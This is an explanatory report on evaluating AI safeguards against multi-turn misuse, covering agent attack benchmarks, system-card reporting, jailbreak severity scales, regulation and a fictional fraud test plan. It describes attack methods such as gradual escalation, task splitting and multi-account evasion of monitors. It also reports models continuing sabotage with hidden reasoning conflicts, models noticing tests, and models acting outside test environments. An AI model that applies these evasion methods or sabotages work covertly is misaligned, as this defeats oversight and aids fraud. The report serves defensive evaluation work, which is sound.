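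A company can't see what an attacker does with competitors' products, or with a weak model on his own computer. Companies could share information about suspicious users, but that would mean passing customers' conversations to competitors. A safety case therefore can't assume that the attacker uses only one product. Its testers should have access to other models, and it should count monitoring as a safeguard only for activity that the company can link together.

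### Agents that use tools

An AI agent can spread an attack over a series of actions, such as searching for a person, opening a file and sending a message. *STAC* (2025) tests agents with sequences of innocent-looking steps that add up to a harmful result. However, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, an agent typically does some lesser harm, such as collecting passwords, several requests before it completes the main task. A monitor that reads the agent's actions might stop the attack in time.

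*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) introduces STING, a testing system that attacks agents through conversation. One model plans the harmful task as a series of steps and invents a harmless-looking persona, and another talks to the agent. Two judges check whether the agent refused and whether it completed the step, and the attacker uses their feedback to decide whether to retry or move on. STING tries up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns each.

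The tasks come from AgentHarm, a public benchmark that normally gives an agent one harmful instruction. Its score reflects how many checks the agent's actions satisfy, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order.

| Agent | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
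| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |

Gemini had the highest score on single prompts but came third with STING. Its rise of 5 points is within the margin of error, while the scores of Qwen and DeepSeek roughly doubled. Part of the rise probably comes from extra attempts, because the STING score counts the best of up to ten plans and the single-prompt score counts only one try.

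Attacks designed for chatbots are a poor test of agents. X-Teaming, one of the stronger conversational attacks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, scored 2.2 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the single prompt scored 16.0. A developer who reused a chatbot test on an agent could wrongly conclude that conversation makes the agent safer.

Talokar and colleagues also measure how soon an attack succeeds. They add up the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded by the first plan, by the second, and so on to the tenth. An attacker who succeeds on 60% of tasks scores 6 if every success comes with the first plan and 0.6 if every success comes with the tenth, although the ordinary success rate is 60% in both cases. A safety case would still need to convert plans into hours to estimate E(r), the extra time needed to evade safeguards.

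The tool-use score doesn't reliably measure what the attacker gained. Agents sometimes used their own knowledge to give the attacker what he wanted, without making the tool calls that the checks test for. At other times they made those calls, but the result didn't help the attacker. Testers should therefore report both the agent's actions and whether the attacker reached his goal.

Simple defences had mixed results on Qwen3-Next. A filter that checked user messages reduced the English score by only 3.8%. An added safety instruction reduced it by 38.9%, but also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.7%.

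### Continuing work that began badly

An agent's history can affect its behaviour even when nobody is attacking it. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models acting as research agents inside an AI company, across 297 scenarios. The institute found no case of sabotage when the models started from the beginning.

The institute then used a different history, in which an agent had already begun to sabotage its task. A separate model produced these records, and the institute cut them off at various points and had the tested model continue. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning and its visible output conflicted in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and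 Sonnet 4.6, and the institute doesn't know why.

These tests concern a model's own conduct rather than misuse, but they show the same gap in the evidence as a single-prompt test. None of the four models misbehaved when they started from the beginning, but three did when they continued from someone else's bad start.

UK AISI urges caution about both results. All four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would. The prepared histories may also never occur in practice. They matter most where several models share work, because one model can then take over a task that another has begun to sabotage. A developer who runs agents this way should start some tests partway through a sabotaged task, and check both whether the model stops the sabotage and whether it reports it.

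## What developers report, what incidents show and what rules require

People outside an AI company usually learn about its attack tests from a system card, the developer's report on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Before using a card as evidence in a safety case, a reader needs to know how many turns the attacker had, who or what the attacker was, which safeguards were running, and what counted as a pass.

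### How system cards report conversations

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has separate sections on single-turn evaluations and multi-turn testing. The single-turn tests include both harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic also added several more complex safeguard tests because models were getting close to perfect scores on the older ones, and a test that every recent model passes can't show whether the next model is safer.

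The only heading in that card that mentions adaptive attackers concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. The attacker is then an outsider, and the user may be the victim. Good results against prompt injection are weak evidence that the model would resist a user who attacks it directly, because that user can see every reply and choose every message.

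OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) separates "static" from "multiturn" jailbreak evaluations. Readers can't tell from the labels alone whether the tests included an attacker who responds to refusals, because a static attack could have ten turns, like the finished dialogues in SafeDialBench, and a multi-turn attacker need not adapt. Google DeepMind combines automated evaluations with manual red teaming by specialist teams, and its Gemini documentation separates content safety from advanced capabilities, according to Business Standard. That division is by subject, so it doesn't show how long the test conversations were.

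The version tested matters as much as the number of turns. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of its most capable model: Claude Fable, which is open to everyone and has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. For version 5.1, Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos, with mixed results compared with Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos 5.1). Testing Mythos is a sensible way to assess the model's own training, since strict outer safeguards could hide a weakness. But most people use Fable, and a test of Mythos can't show whether Fable's classifiers would detect a gradual escalation.

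Fable also complicates multi-turn testing because it doesn't write every reply. When its classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). One conversation can therefore contain replies from two models. Testers who don't record which model wrote each reply could credit Fable with a refusal that came from Opus, or miss an attack that uses the older model's answers to prepare a later request to Fable.

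SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological security, had access to several configurations of a newer OpenAI model before its release on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what happened when its testers made requests about evading biosecurity screening:

| Configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra | Result on the screening-evasion requests |
|---|---|
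| Early version, outer biological classifiers off | Rarely refused |
| Updated version, outer biological classifiers off | Refused every request |
| Versions with full production safeguards | Refused throughout |

A tester with access only to the production versions would have seen nothing wrong, although the model's own refusals had almost disappeared and anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem, and OpenAI supplied the updated version. This is a good argument for giving outside testers access to each layer separately. The repair is harder to assess because the benchmark that exposed the fault was also used to confirm the fix. A stronger check would use new requests, including some that arrive late in a conversation.

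In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it changed the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A developer therefore can't assume that last year's multi-turn results still hold for a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on threat modelling, including one on biological and chemical threats, next to its account of the safeguards, which makes it easier for a reviewer to compare the attackers the company expects with those it tested against.

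Test results may also become less representative of ordinary use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Long simulated conversations could make the problem worse, because each artificial message gives the model another clue. Testers could check for this by comparing pass rates between conversations where the model mentions a test and those where it doesn't, though a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

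### An independent comparison

The security company Gray Swan tests models from many developers in the same way, which avoids some of the differences between system cards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The score is the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse.

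The attacks include both single prompts and conversations, so a combined score can hide a large difference between their success rates. If half the attacks were single prompts and none of those succeeded, a score of 5.7% would mean that 11.4% of the conversations succeeded.

The number of attempts a test allows also affects its result. Gray Swan measures prompt injection as the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 2.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. That score can't be compared directly with the 5.7% for chemical weapons requests, which is the chance of success in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, a 5.7% chance per attempt would grow to about 59% over 15 attempts, and iAfrica reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

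### Anthropic's election tests

In April 2026 Anthropic published results from single-turn and multi-turn tests of election-related misuse for two Claude models. The models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 single prompts, but did so 94% and 90% of the time in simulated influence operations, where a user works over several turns on a covert campaign to sway opinion.

A safety case that cited only the single-prompt results would have looked almost perfect. With no failures in 600 independent prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate for prompts of that kind. The bound does not cover conversations, and both conversational failure rates are more than ten times as high.

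However, the comparison doesn't show that conversation weakened the models' judgement. Influence operations may simply be harder to handle than the average election question. Much of the apparent drop could also come from conversations having more replies, if one bad reply is enough to fail a conversation. For example, with ten replies per conversation, a model that replied well 99.4% of the time, independently at each turn, would pass 94% of conversations, and one that replied well 99% of the time would pass 90%.

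The developer's choice of remedy depends on the explanation. If bad replies occur at a steady low rate, better refusal training on all messages might help, but a failure that appears only after a long build-up needs training on whole conversations.

Influence operations can involve actions as well as text. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on malicious influence campaigns in Anthropic's November system card, which Anthropic places under agentic safety. An agent that opens accounts and posts messages could run more of a campaign than a chatbot that drafts slogans, and a transcript of its replies alone wouldn't show how much it had done.

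### Simulated users and the rule that one bad reply is a failure

In its general advice of 13 November, Anthropic recommends that one AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes, so that the same scenario can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. Anthropic's reason, which Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, is that a model that copes with the first message "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

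Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a check on whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input". This definition covers conversations if the input is the whole history, but a developer could easily read "input" more narrowly and test only the latest message.

Like any-turn scoring of attacks, this pass rule makes results depend on conversation length. A developer could raise its pass rate by ending the simulated conversations at turn five instead of turn ten. Published results therefore need to include the turn limit and, ideally, the share of conversations that had failed by each turn. Readers could then see whether most failures happened right away or were still accumulating when the test stopped.

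The rule can also combine opposite mistakes. Anthropic argues that a model which refuses to engage with a suicidal user has failed, even though it would score well on a test of refusals. If a single failure rate includes both unnecessary refusals and harmful compliance, a developer could reduce it by fixing the refusals while harmful compliance stayed the same or got worse. A safety case about misuse should report the two rates separately.

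Because each simulated conversation can take a different course, one run per scenario isn't enough. Anthropic asks developers to report statistical uncertainty and to document the test configuration so that others can repeat the tests. It also wants them to check automated judges against human experts, for the reasons shown by earlier experiments. According to Business Standard, Anthropic distinguishes observational tests, which measure how a model behaves, from causal tests, which measure whether a change to the model or its safeguards made a difference. A developer that adds a conversation-level classifier would need a causal test in which the same simulated users attack the product with and without it. Otherwise, a better score in the next system card could come from a new model or easier scenarios rather than from the classifier.

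Realistic tests of agents can be risky because some run with safeguards off, and a model may then act outside the intended test environment. After several incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access and began real-time monitoring of the web-search tests that still need it. The precaution is reasonable, but a test on a simulated internet may miss attacks that depend on real websites or accounts. A safety case that relies on simulated tests should give a reason to think the agent would behave the same way online.

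### The Fable 5 episode

Until recently, companies had no common way to judge the severity of a jailbreak found after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that the company deliberately set to be cautious, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Later that month, Anthropic suspended the model after a reported jailbreak, then made it available again on 1 July.

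After the return, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should block. It divides requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which professionals also do but which Anthropic blocks until it can better identify legitimate users.
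- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, which the classifiers sometimes block as a precaution.
- **Benign use**, such as fixing known flaws or analysing logs, which they should allow.

Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin", and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wide margin could help against gradual escalation, because the classifiers may stop a conversation while the requests are still ambiguous. It would help less against someone who splits a task into clearly benign parts. A wide margin also blocks more requests from honest users.

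These classifiers don't cover fraud and social engineering without malware, so the romance scammer would only have to get past other safeguards. A developer therefore can't cite strong cybersecurity classifiers as evidence that its product resists multi-turn misuse in general.

The scope has also changed between versions. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 does, so a reply that counted as a jailbreak in July might be permitted in September. If a developer applies the old labels to the new model, the jailbreak success rate will rise even though no safeguard has failed. If it updates the labels, the two rates aren't comparable. A developer can solve both problems by scoring both versions under both policies.

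By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That may be true if the company removed mostly false alarms, but fewer blocks could equally mean that more attacks get through. Running the same attacks against both versions, with the same limit on attempts, would show whether more of them succeed against Fable 5.2.

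### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Alongside the list, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
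- **Breadth** measures how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill he needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily he can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can't lower it, but they can raise it, for instance when no quick fix exists or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous combined with another.

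Capability gain measures uplift, as one of Anthropic's examples shows. The example involves Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same reply would score zero.

Conversation length isn't one of the axes, and it probably shouldn't be. A forty-turn attack that needs a skilled person to steer it would score low on ease of weaponization. If someone published a program that ran all forty turns automatically, its scores for ease of weaponization and discoverability would both rise, even though the model and the conversation would be the same. A developer who had dismissed the manual attack because it took too long would have to reassess it.

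The scale fits decomposition attacks less well. Reviewers measure what a single successful jailbreak gives the attacker, but an attacker who splits a task across requests may send only ones that the safeguards are meant to allow. In that case, no safeguard has failed in the ordinary sense, and reviewers may have no jailbreak to score, even if the combined answers are dangerous.

Discoverability also depends on whether a technique has been disclosed. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero, while one that is already public gets the maximum. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, where researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks privately. Private reporting gives the company time to respond, but other developers may have the same weakness and not hear about it unless the technique is published, which would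 also alert attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a shared framework for grading jailbreaks in November. *Explained* (Kumari) lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which closely resemble Anthropic's. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Forum has invited comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks, so developers shouldn't yet treat its scores as settled.

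Severity scores can help a developer decide what to fix first, but they apply only to jailbreaks that someone has found. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and it is stronger evidence that no critical jailbreak exists if the testers held long conversations.

Anthropic's February risk report gives particular attention to jailbreaks that are universal, highly effective and publicly known. For chemical and biological weapons, the company searches for such jailbreaks and fixes the ones it finds. This priority is reasonable against attackers with few resources, who are more likely to copy a method than invent one. A safety case would still need an argument about attackers who adapt a published method in conversation after the original stops working.

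### What covert tests and access failures show

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok across two scenarios. All four chatbots refused at first but then gave information that GAO considered viable for planning attacks (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*), so a test that stopped at the first refusal would have passed all four.

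Four conversations are too few to estimate precisely how often such attacks work. Even if all four succeeded and were a random sample of similar attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 47% at 95% confidence. The testers chose the scenarios and approach, so the sample wasn't random and that bound doesn't apply to ordinary users. An answer that looks useful for planning also doesn't show uplift.

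One well-documented, reproducible conversation can refute a universal claim, such as a developer's claim that users cannot get past a refusal by continuing the conversation. It can't refute a claim that such attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. Reports of individual conversations are therefore most useful for refuting strong claims and as starting points for tests. They are much more useful when investigators give the developer the full transcript, the model version and the number of failed attempts.

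Another incident involved no jailbreak. About 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic models with the biological-weapons filters off and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An internal setting had disabled both blocking and logging. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than just rate a fixed set of answers.

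In its February risk report, Anthropic listed manual vetting of people exempt from the classifiers as one of its protections. But outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out a person seeking to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

These figures measure opportunities for misuse, not actual misuse. They show that, in a safety case, even a perfect result from thousands of hours of red teaming wouldn't cover someone who reaches the model by another route. Because of the missing logs, monitors also couldn't link a contractor's messages at the time. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the human messages, but this would reveal a decomposition attack only if the review considered messages together.

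### What laws and standards ask for

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to help show compliance, adds that safeguards should be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example. Its possible methods include red teaming, benchmarks and simulations. These provisions set no minimum number of turns and don't expressly require an attacker who adapts.

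They may require both indirectly. Under the Code, developers should match the skill that relevant misusers would have at getting results from the model. If those people can reply to a refusal, a test that doesn't allow replies is hard to reconcile with that instruction. The reference to the state of the art also supports this reading, now that Anthropic and OpenAI both run multi-turn evaluations. But a regulator would have to make that argument, and a company could answer that it tested conversations with six fixed messages. The wording quoted here doesn't settle whether that would be enough.

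The voluntary *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations use red teaming to assess a system's resistance to several kinds of attack, and regularly check whether people can circumvent its safety measures. It also warns that laboratory tests and benchmarks may not predict behaviour in real use. A developer could cite that warning as a reason to test conversations, but the recommendations don't specify how many turns or attempts tests should allow.

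California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. Developers can choose their own attack tests, but they must follow the framework they publish. A company that promises adaptive multi-turn tests is therefore legally required to run them, while a competitor that promises only "adversarial testing" has much more freedom to choose its tests. This could discourage companies from making precise promises.

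The California law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk and the loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A jailbreak that hasn't yet led to serious harm generally wouldn't qualify, even if it is universal and works in any conversation, so state officials might first hear of it from a researcher or a newspaper.

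## A worked threat model and test plan

Finch 3.1 is a fictional general-purpose assistant. Its maker, a fictional company of 80 people, wants to claim that Finch doesn't help organised fraud. Every number in this section is invented unless it has a named source.

The company follows the five steps in AISI's February 2025 *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

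### The claim and its scope

For the first step, AISI suggests turning a usage rule into a requirement. Finch's rule that "users may not commit fraud" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from getting useful help with fraud". Nobody could test that sentence yet, because it names no attacker or product and doesn't define "useful". The company therefore writes:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, using Finch 3.1 in the consumer app with its default settings will save fraudsters no working time compared with the tools they already have. This claim covers fraud against individuals by the casual attacker and the organised group described below.

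The company measures time so that it doesn't need a full uplift model. As Clymer and colleagues point out, test results are easy to interpret when evading the safeguards clearly takes more time than the assistant would save. But working time doesn't capture quality. A fraudster who saves no time might still get more persuasive messages, so the company lists this as an open doubt.

The claim doesn't cover Finch's API, where customers can write their own system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation). GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting on safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model. The same reasoning applies to fraud, so the API will need its own claim.

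### What counts as help with fraud

The company takes its list of tasks from an AI Security Institute study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The study divides fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, falsification, contact with victims, evading detection, and scaling up. The researchers tested fourteen models on romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft, with two prompts per stage. Only 5.6% of replies contained ready-to-use material, and the researchers concluded that the models gave relatively little help unless users made an extensive effort to get round the safeguards.

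The results in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) are less reassuring. Ten models received an ordinary system prompt telling them to play the seller in a marketplace scam. Eight of them did so in almost every conversation, and 61% of the 1,200 conversations ended with the buyer paying in advance. A language model played the buyer, so that figure doesn't show how many real people would pay. But the experiment did test whether a model will do a fraudster's work for him, which Mai and colleagues didn't. The company therefore writes 60 tasks, ten for each stage, and includes requests to write replies to victims as well as requests for advice.

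A task counts as achieved if Finch produces material that a fraudster could use immediately, which is level 4 of 6 on the scale that Mai and colleagues used for practical usefulness. In their study, 11.5% of replies reached level 3, a customised draft that needs more work, so counting those as successes would have doubled the success rate. The company reports success rates at both thresholds.

The company also needs to know how long the work takes without Finch. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would provide. The company instead asks volunteers to use a search engine to prepare a harmless campaign of similar difficulty, which takes them 15 hours on average.

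### Two attackers

| | Casual attacker | Organised group |
|---|---|---|
| People | One | Five |
| Time | Up to 20 hours in total | 40 hours a week for six months |
| Accounts | One at a time | 30, with replacements |
| Money | £100 | £20,000 |
| Skill | Can copy jailbreaks from the internet | One member can write software and invent attacks |
| Other tools | Search engine | Search engine and open-weight models |
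| Aim | 12 usable pieces of help, two for each stage | The same, plus messages to victims for six months |

The testers have to reproduce these resources, because the company learns little from a prompt that merely describes a more skilled criminal. Mai and colleagues wrote separate prompts for lone amateurs, lone technical users and organised groups, and found that the type of criminal barely affected the replies. An organised group is more dangerous because it can try more often, use more accounts and learn from its failures.

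### The coverage table

For the second step, the company lists its safeguards under the three headings that AISI suggests. Its system safeguards are refusal training and a classifier that reads the whole conversation. Its access safeguards are phone verification and account bans. Its maintenance safeguards are weekly updates to the classifier and a channel for reporting jailbreaks.

The third step is to gather evidence. The table has a row for each kind of attack described earlier and one for attackers who mix methods. In the table, "adaptive program" means an automated adaptive attacker.

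| Kind of attack | In scope? | Test | Budget | Judge reads | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | Yes, it takes the least effort | Written list | 1 prompt per task | The reply | 1 of 60 tasks | The list may miss common wordings |
| Repeated or varied prompts | Yes, it needs no skill | Adaptive program, new conversation each time | 50 prompts per task | Each reply | 9 of 60 | More prompts might achieve more |
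| Gradual escalation | Yes, it needs only patience | Adaptive program | 5 conversations of 10 turns per task | Every reply, with its history | 18 of 60 | Successes were still increasing at the fifth conversation |
| Early role or framing | Yes, fraudsters use cover stories | Adaptive program with 12 prepared roles | Same | Same | 14 of 60 | Twelve roles are few |
| Reframing after a refusal | Yes, anyone can do it | Adaptive program, starting from a refusal | Same | Same | 11 of 60 | The program sometimes gave up early |
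| Splitting within a conversation | Yes, the parts look harmless | Adaptive program with a plan for each task | Same | All replies together | 21 of 60 | Human reviewers disagreed about six tasks |
| Very long context | Yes, the app accepts 20,000 words | Prepared texts of three lengths | 3 conversations per task | Last reply | 4 of 60 | English only |
| Splitting across accounts or models | Yes, for the organised group | Two specialist teams | 420 hours and 30 accounts per team | Everything the team collected | Working method after 60 hours | Only two teams |
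| Tools or stored memory | No, the app has neither | None | None | None | Not tested | Must be tested if the app adds either |
| Free choice of methods | Yes, attackers mix methods | 20 individual testers | 20 hours each | The 12 finished pieces | Fastest full set took 16 hours | No tester was a real fraudster |

The judge is a language model. Two former fraud investigators recheck every success and a random sample of failures, because Mai and colleagues found that their automated judge agreed with human experts on practical usefulness less well than the experts agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

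The tester also needs a checkable definition of a successful attack. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, warns that a cooperative reply may advance an attack without achieving its goal. It recommends checking outcomes against explicit criteria and recording how they came about. The company therefore keeps the full transcript of every attack, including failed ones.

### Why "a 2% attack success rate" fails review

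Suppose the company writes in its first draft only that "Finch 3.1 has an attack success rate of 2%". The figure is accurate for the gradual escalation test, in which 60 of 3,000 replies contained usable help. A reviewer would still have to reject the claim because it doesn't specify the attack, the budget, the judge or what counts as one attack. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends fixing attempt budgets in advance and reporting them with the attack generator, the judge, the stopping rule, the dependence among attempts and the uncertainty.

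The same test gives three different success rates:

| Unit | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 60 of 3,000 | 2% |
| Conversations | 45 of 300 | 15% |
| Tasks, with five conversations each | 18 of 60 | 30% |

The last row is the most relevant to a fraudster because it shows whether he gets help with his task. The first row shows how much of what he types doesn't help him.

The uncertainty changes too. If the company treated all 3,000 replies as independent, it would report 2% with a margin of half a point. That margin would be too narrow, because replies in one conversation are related, and so are the five conversations about one task. For such data, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors and reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. In one real test, he found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary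 one. For Finch, four tasks succeeded in all five conversations and 42 succeeded in none. Clustering by task widens the margin on the 15% from ±4 points to about ±7.5.

Sixty tasks are also few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for error bars when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. For the share of tasks, the company therefore uses a Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and runs from 20% to 43%. The revised statement reads:

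We tested Finch 3.1 in a copy of the consumer app, with default settings, against a program that adapted its messages to the replies. The program made five attempts at each of 60 fraud tasks, with ten messages per attempt, and didn't stop after a success. It got usable help with 18 tasks (30%, 95% interval 20% to 43%) and in 45 of 300 conversations (15%, margin ±7.5 points, clustered by task). With only one conversation per task, it would have got help with 9 tasks on average, instead of 18.

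The product's safety has not changed since the first draft, but a reviewer can now see that a persistent attacker gets help with nearly a third of the tasks and would probably achieve more with more attempts.

### The matched single-turn baseline

To find out whether conversation itself helps the attacker, the company repeats the test with the same program, the same 60 tasks, 50 messages per task and the same judge, but starts a new conversation for every message. This also produces 60 successes in 3,000 replies, so both tests have an attack success rate of 2% per reply. However, the program completes only 9 tasks with single prompts, compared with 18 in conversations.

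Attacks succeeded on seven tasks in both tests, on 11 only in conversations and on two only with single prompts. Miller recommends comparing results question by question, because this removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Here the difference of 15 points has a margin of error of about ±11 points if the company pairs the tasks. Without pairing, the margin is about ±15 points, and the company could barely distinguish the difference from chance.

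The two tasks that succeeded only with single prompts are a reason to keep both tests.

### Combining the results into a claim about effort

The seven automated attacks each completed between 1 and 21 of the 60 tasks. An attacker who knows the best method can complete 35% of the tasks, and one who tries all seven can complete 27, or 45%. The company could report the average of 19%, but that is not the success rate of any actual attacker, and adding weak attacks would lower it without making Finch any safer.

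The company combines its results by four rules instead:

1. Convert each successful method into the hours an attacker needs, including the time to find it and to replace banned accounts.
2. For each attacker, take the method that needs the fewest hours.
3. Let some testers mix methods freely, because a combination may be faster than any single method.
4. If no tester succeeds, report the hours spent as a limit of the test. Don't record the method as impossible.

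Talokar and colleagues similarly treat red teaming as a question of how long the first jailbreak takes within a budget, with separate limits on the number of strategies and the number of turns.

For the casual attacker, the fastest of the 20 testers needed 16 hours to collect all 12 pieces of help, one hour more than the work takes with a search engine. Another needed 19 hours, and the others ran out of time. The claim holds in this test, but only because of the bans. The fastest tester's 16 hours consist of ten hours of work and three hours to replace each of the two accounts he would have lost. If bans stopped working, he would finish five hours sooner than with a search engine.

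Twenty testers are also too few to rule out faster attackers. None finished within 15 hours, but at 95% confidence, up to 14% of similarly skilled people might. Thousands of people may try, so some could well save time.

For the organised group, the company compares methods over six months. The group's five members would otherwise spend 1,040 hours writing to victims (40 hours a week for 26 weeks). One specialist team took 60 hours to find a way to split the work across accounts, then needed ten hours a week to keep it going, a total of 320 hours. The company then changes its monitoring to link accounts that send similar material, and tests again.

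| Method | Hours before the change | Hours after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting across accounts | 320 | 1,950 |
| Gradual escalation with a role | 450 | 450 |
| Repeated single prompts | 900 | 900 |
| Average of the three | 557 | 1,100 |
| **Fewest hours** | **320** | **450** |

After the change, an organised group can switch to gradual escalation and save 590 hours. A company that relied on the average, which is now higher than 1,040 hours, would wrongly conclude that such groups no longer save time. The change was still worthwhile because it reduced the group's saving by 130 hours, but the original claim is false for organised fraud.

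In the fifth step, AISI asks the developer to decide whether all the evidence justifies the claim, and sees value in sharing the justification with outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed. Finch's maker can keep improving the product, or it can publish a narrower claim:

> In our tests, no casual attacker saved time by using Finch 3.1 in the consumer app, although we can't rule out that up to 14% of similarly skilled people would. An organised group could save about 590 hours over six months.

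The second sentence is unwelcome in a product announcement, but it gives the managers who decide on release something definite to accept or refuse and shows them what to fix next.

### Testing for needless refusals

The company could make all these hours look better by having Finch refuse anything related to money, dating or identity, so it also runs 400 harmless conversations. In some, people ask whether an email is a scam, or how to recover after losing money to one. In others, the user is a bank's trainer, a crime novelist, or a nephew who really is helping his widowed aunt to date. The company designs many of these conversations to start innocently and become more pointed, like the attacks, because a classifier that reads whole conversations could confuse the two.

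Fraud is a hard case for such a classifier. Mai and colleagues found that presenting a request as legitimate made a large difference for identity theft, which involved more technical requests, and a smaller one for romance and executive fraud. They attribute this to the unclear boundary between honest and harmful requests in social matters. A rule that stops a scammer from asking how to write a warm first message would also stop many lonely people from asking the same thing.

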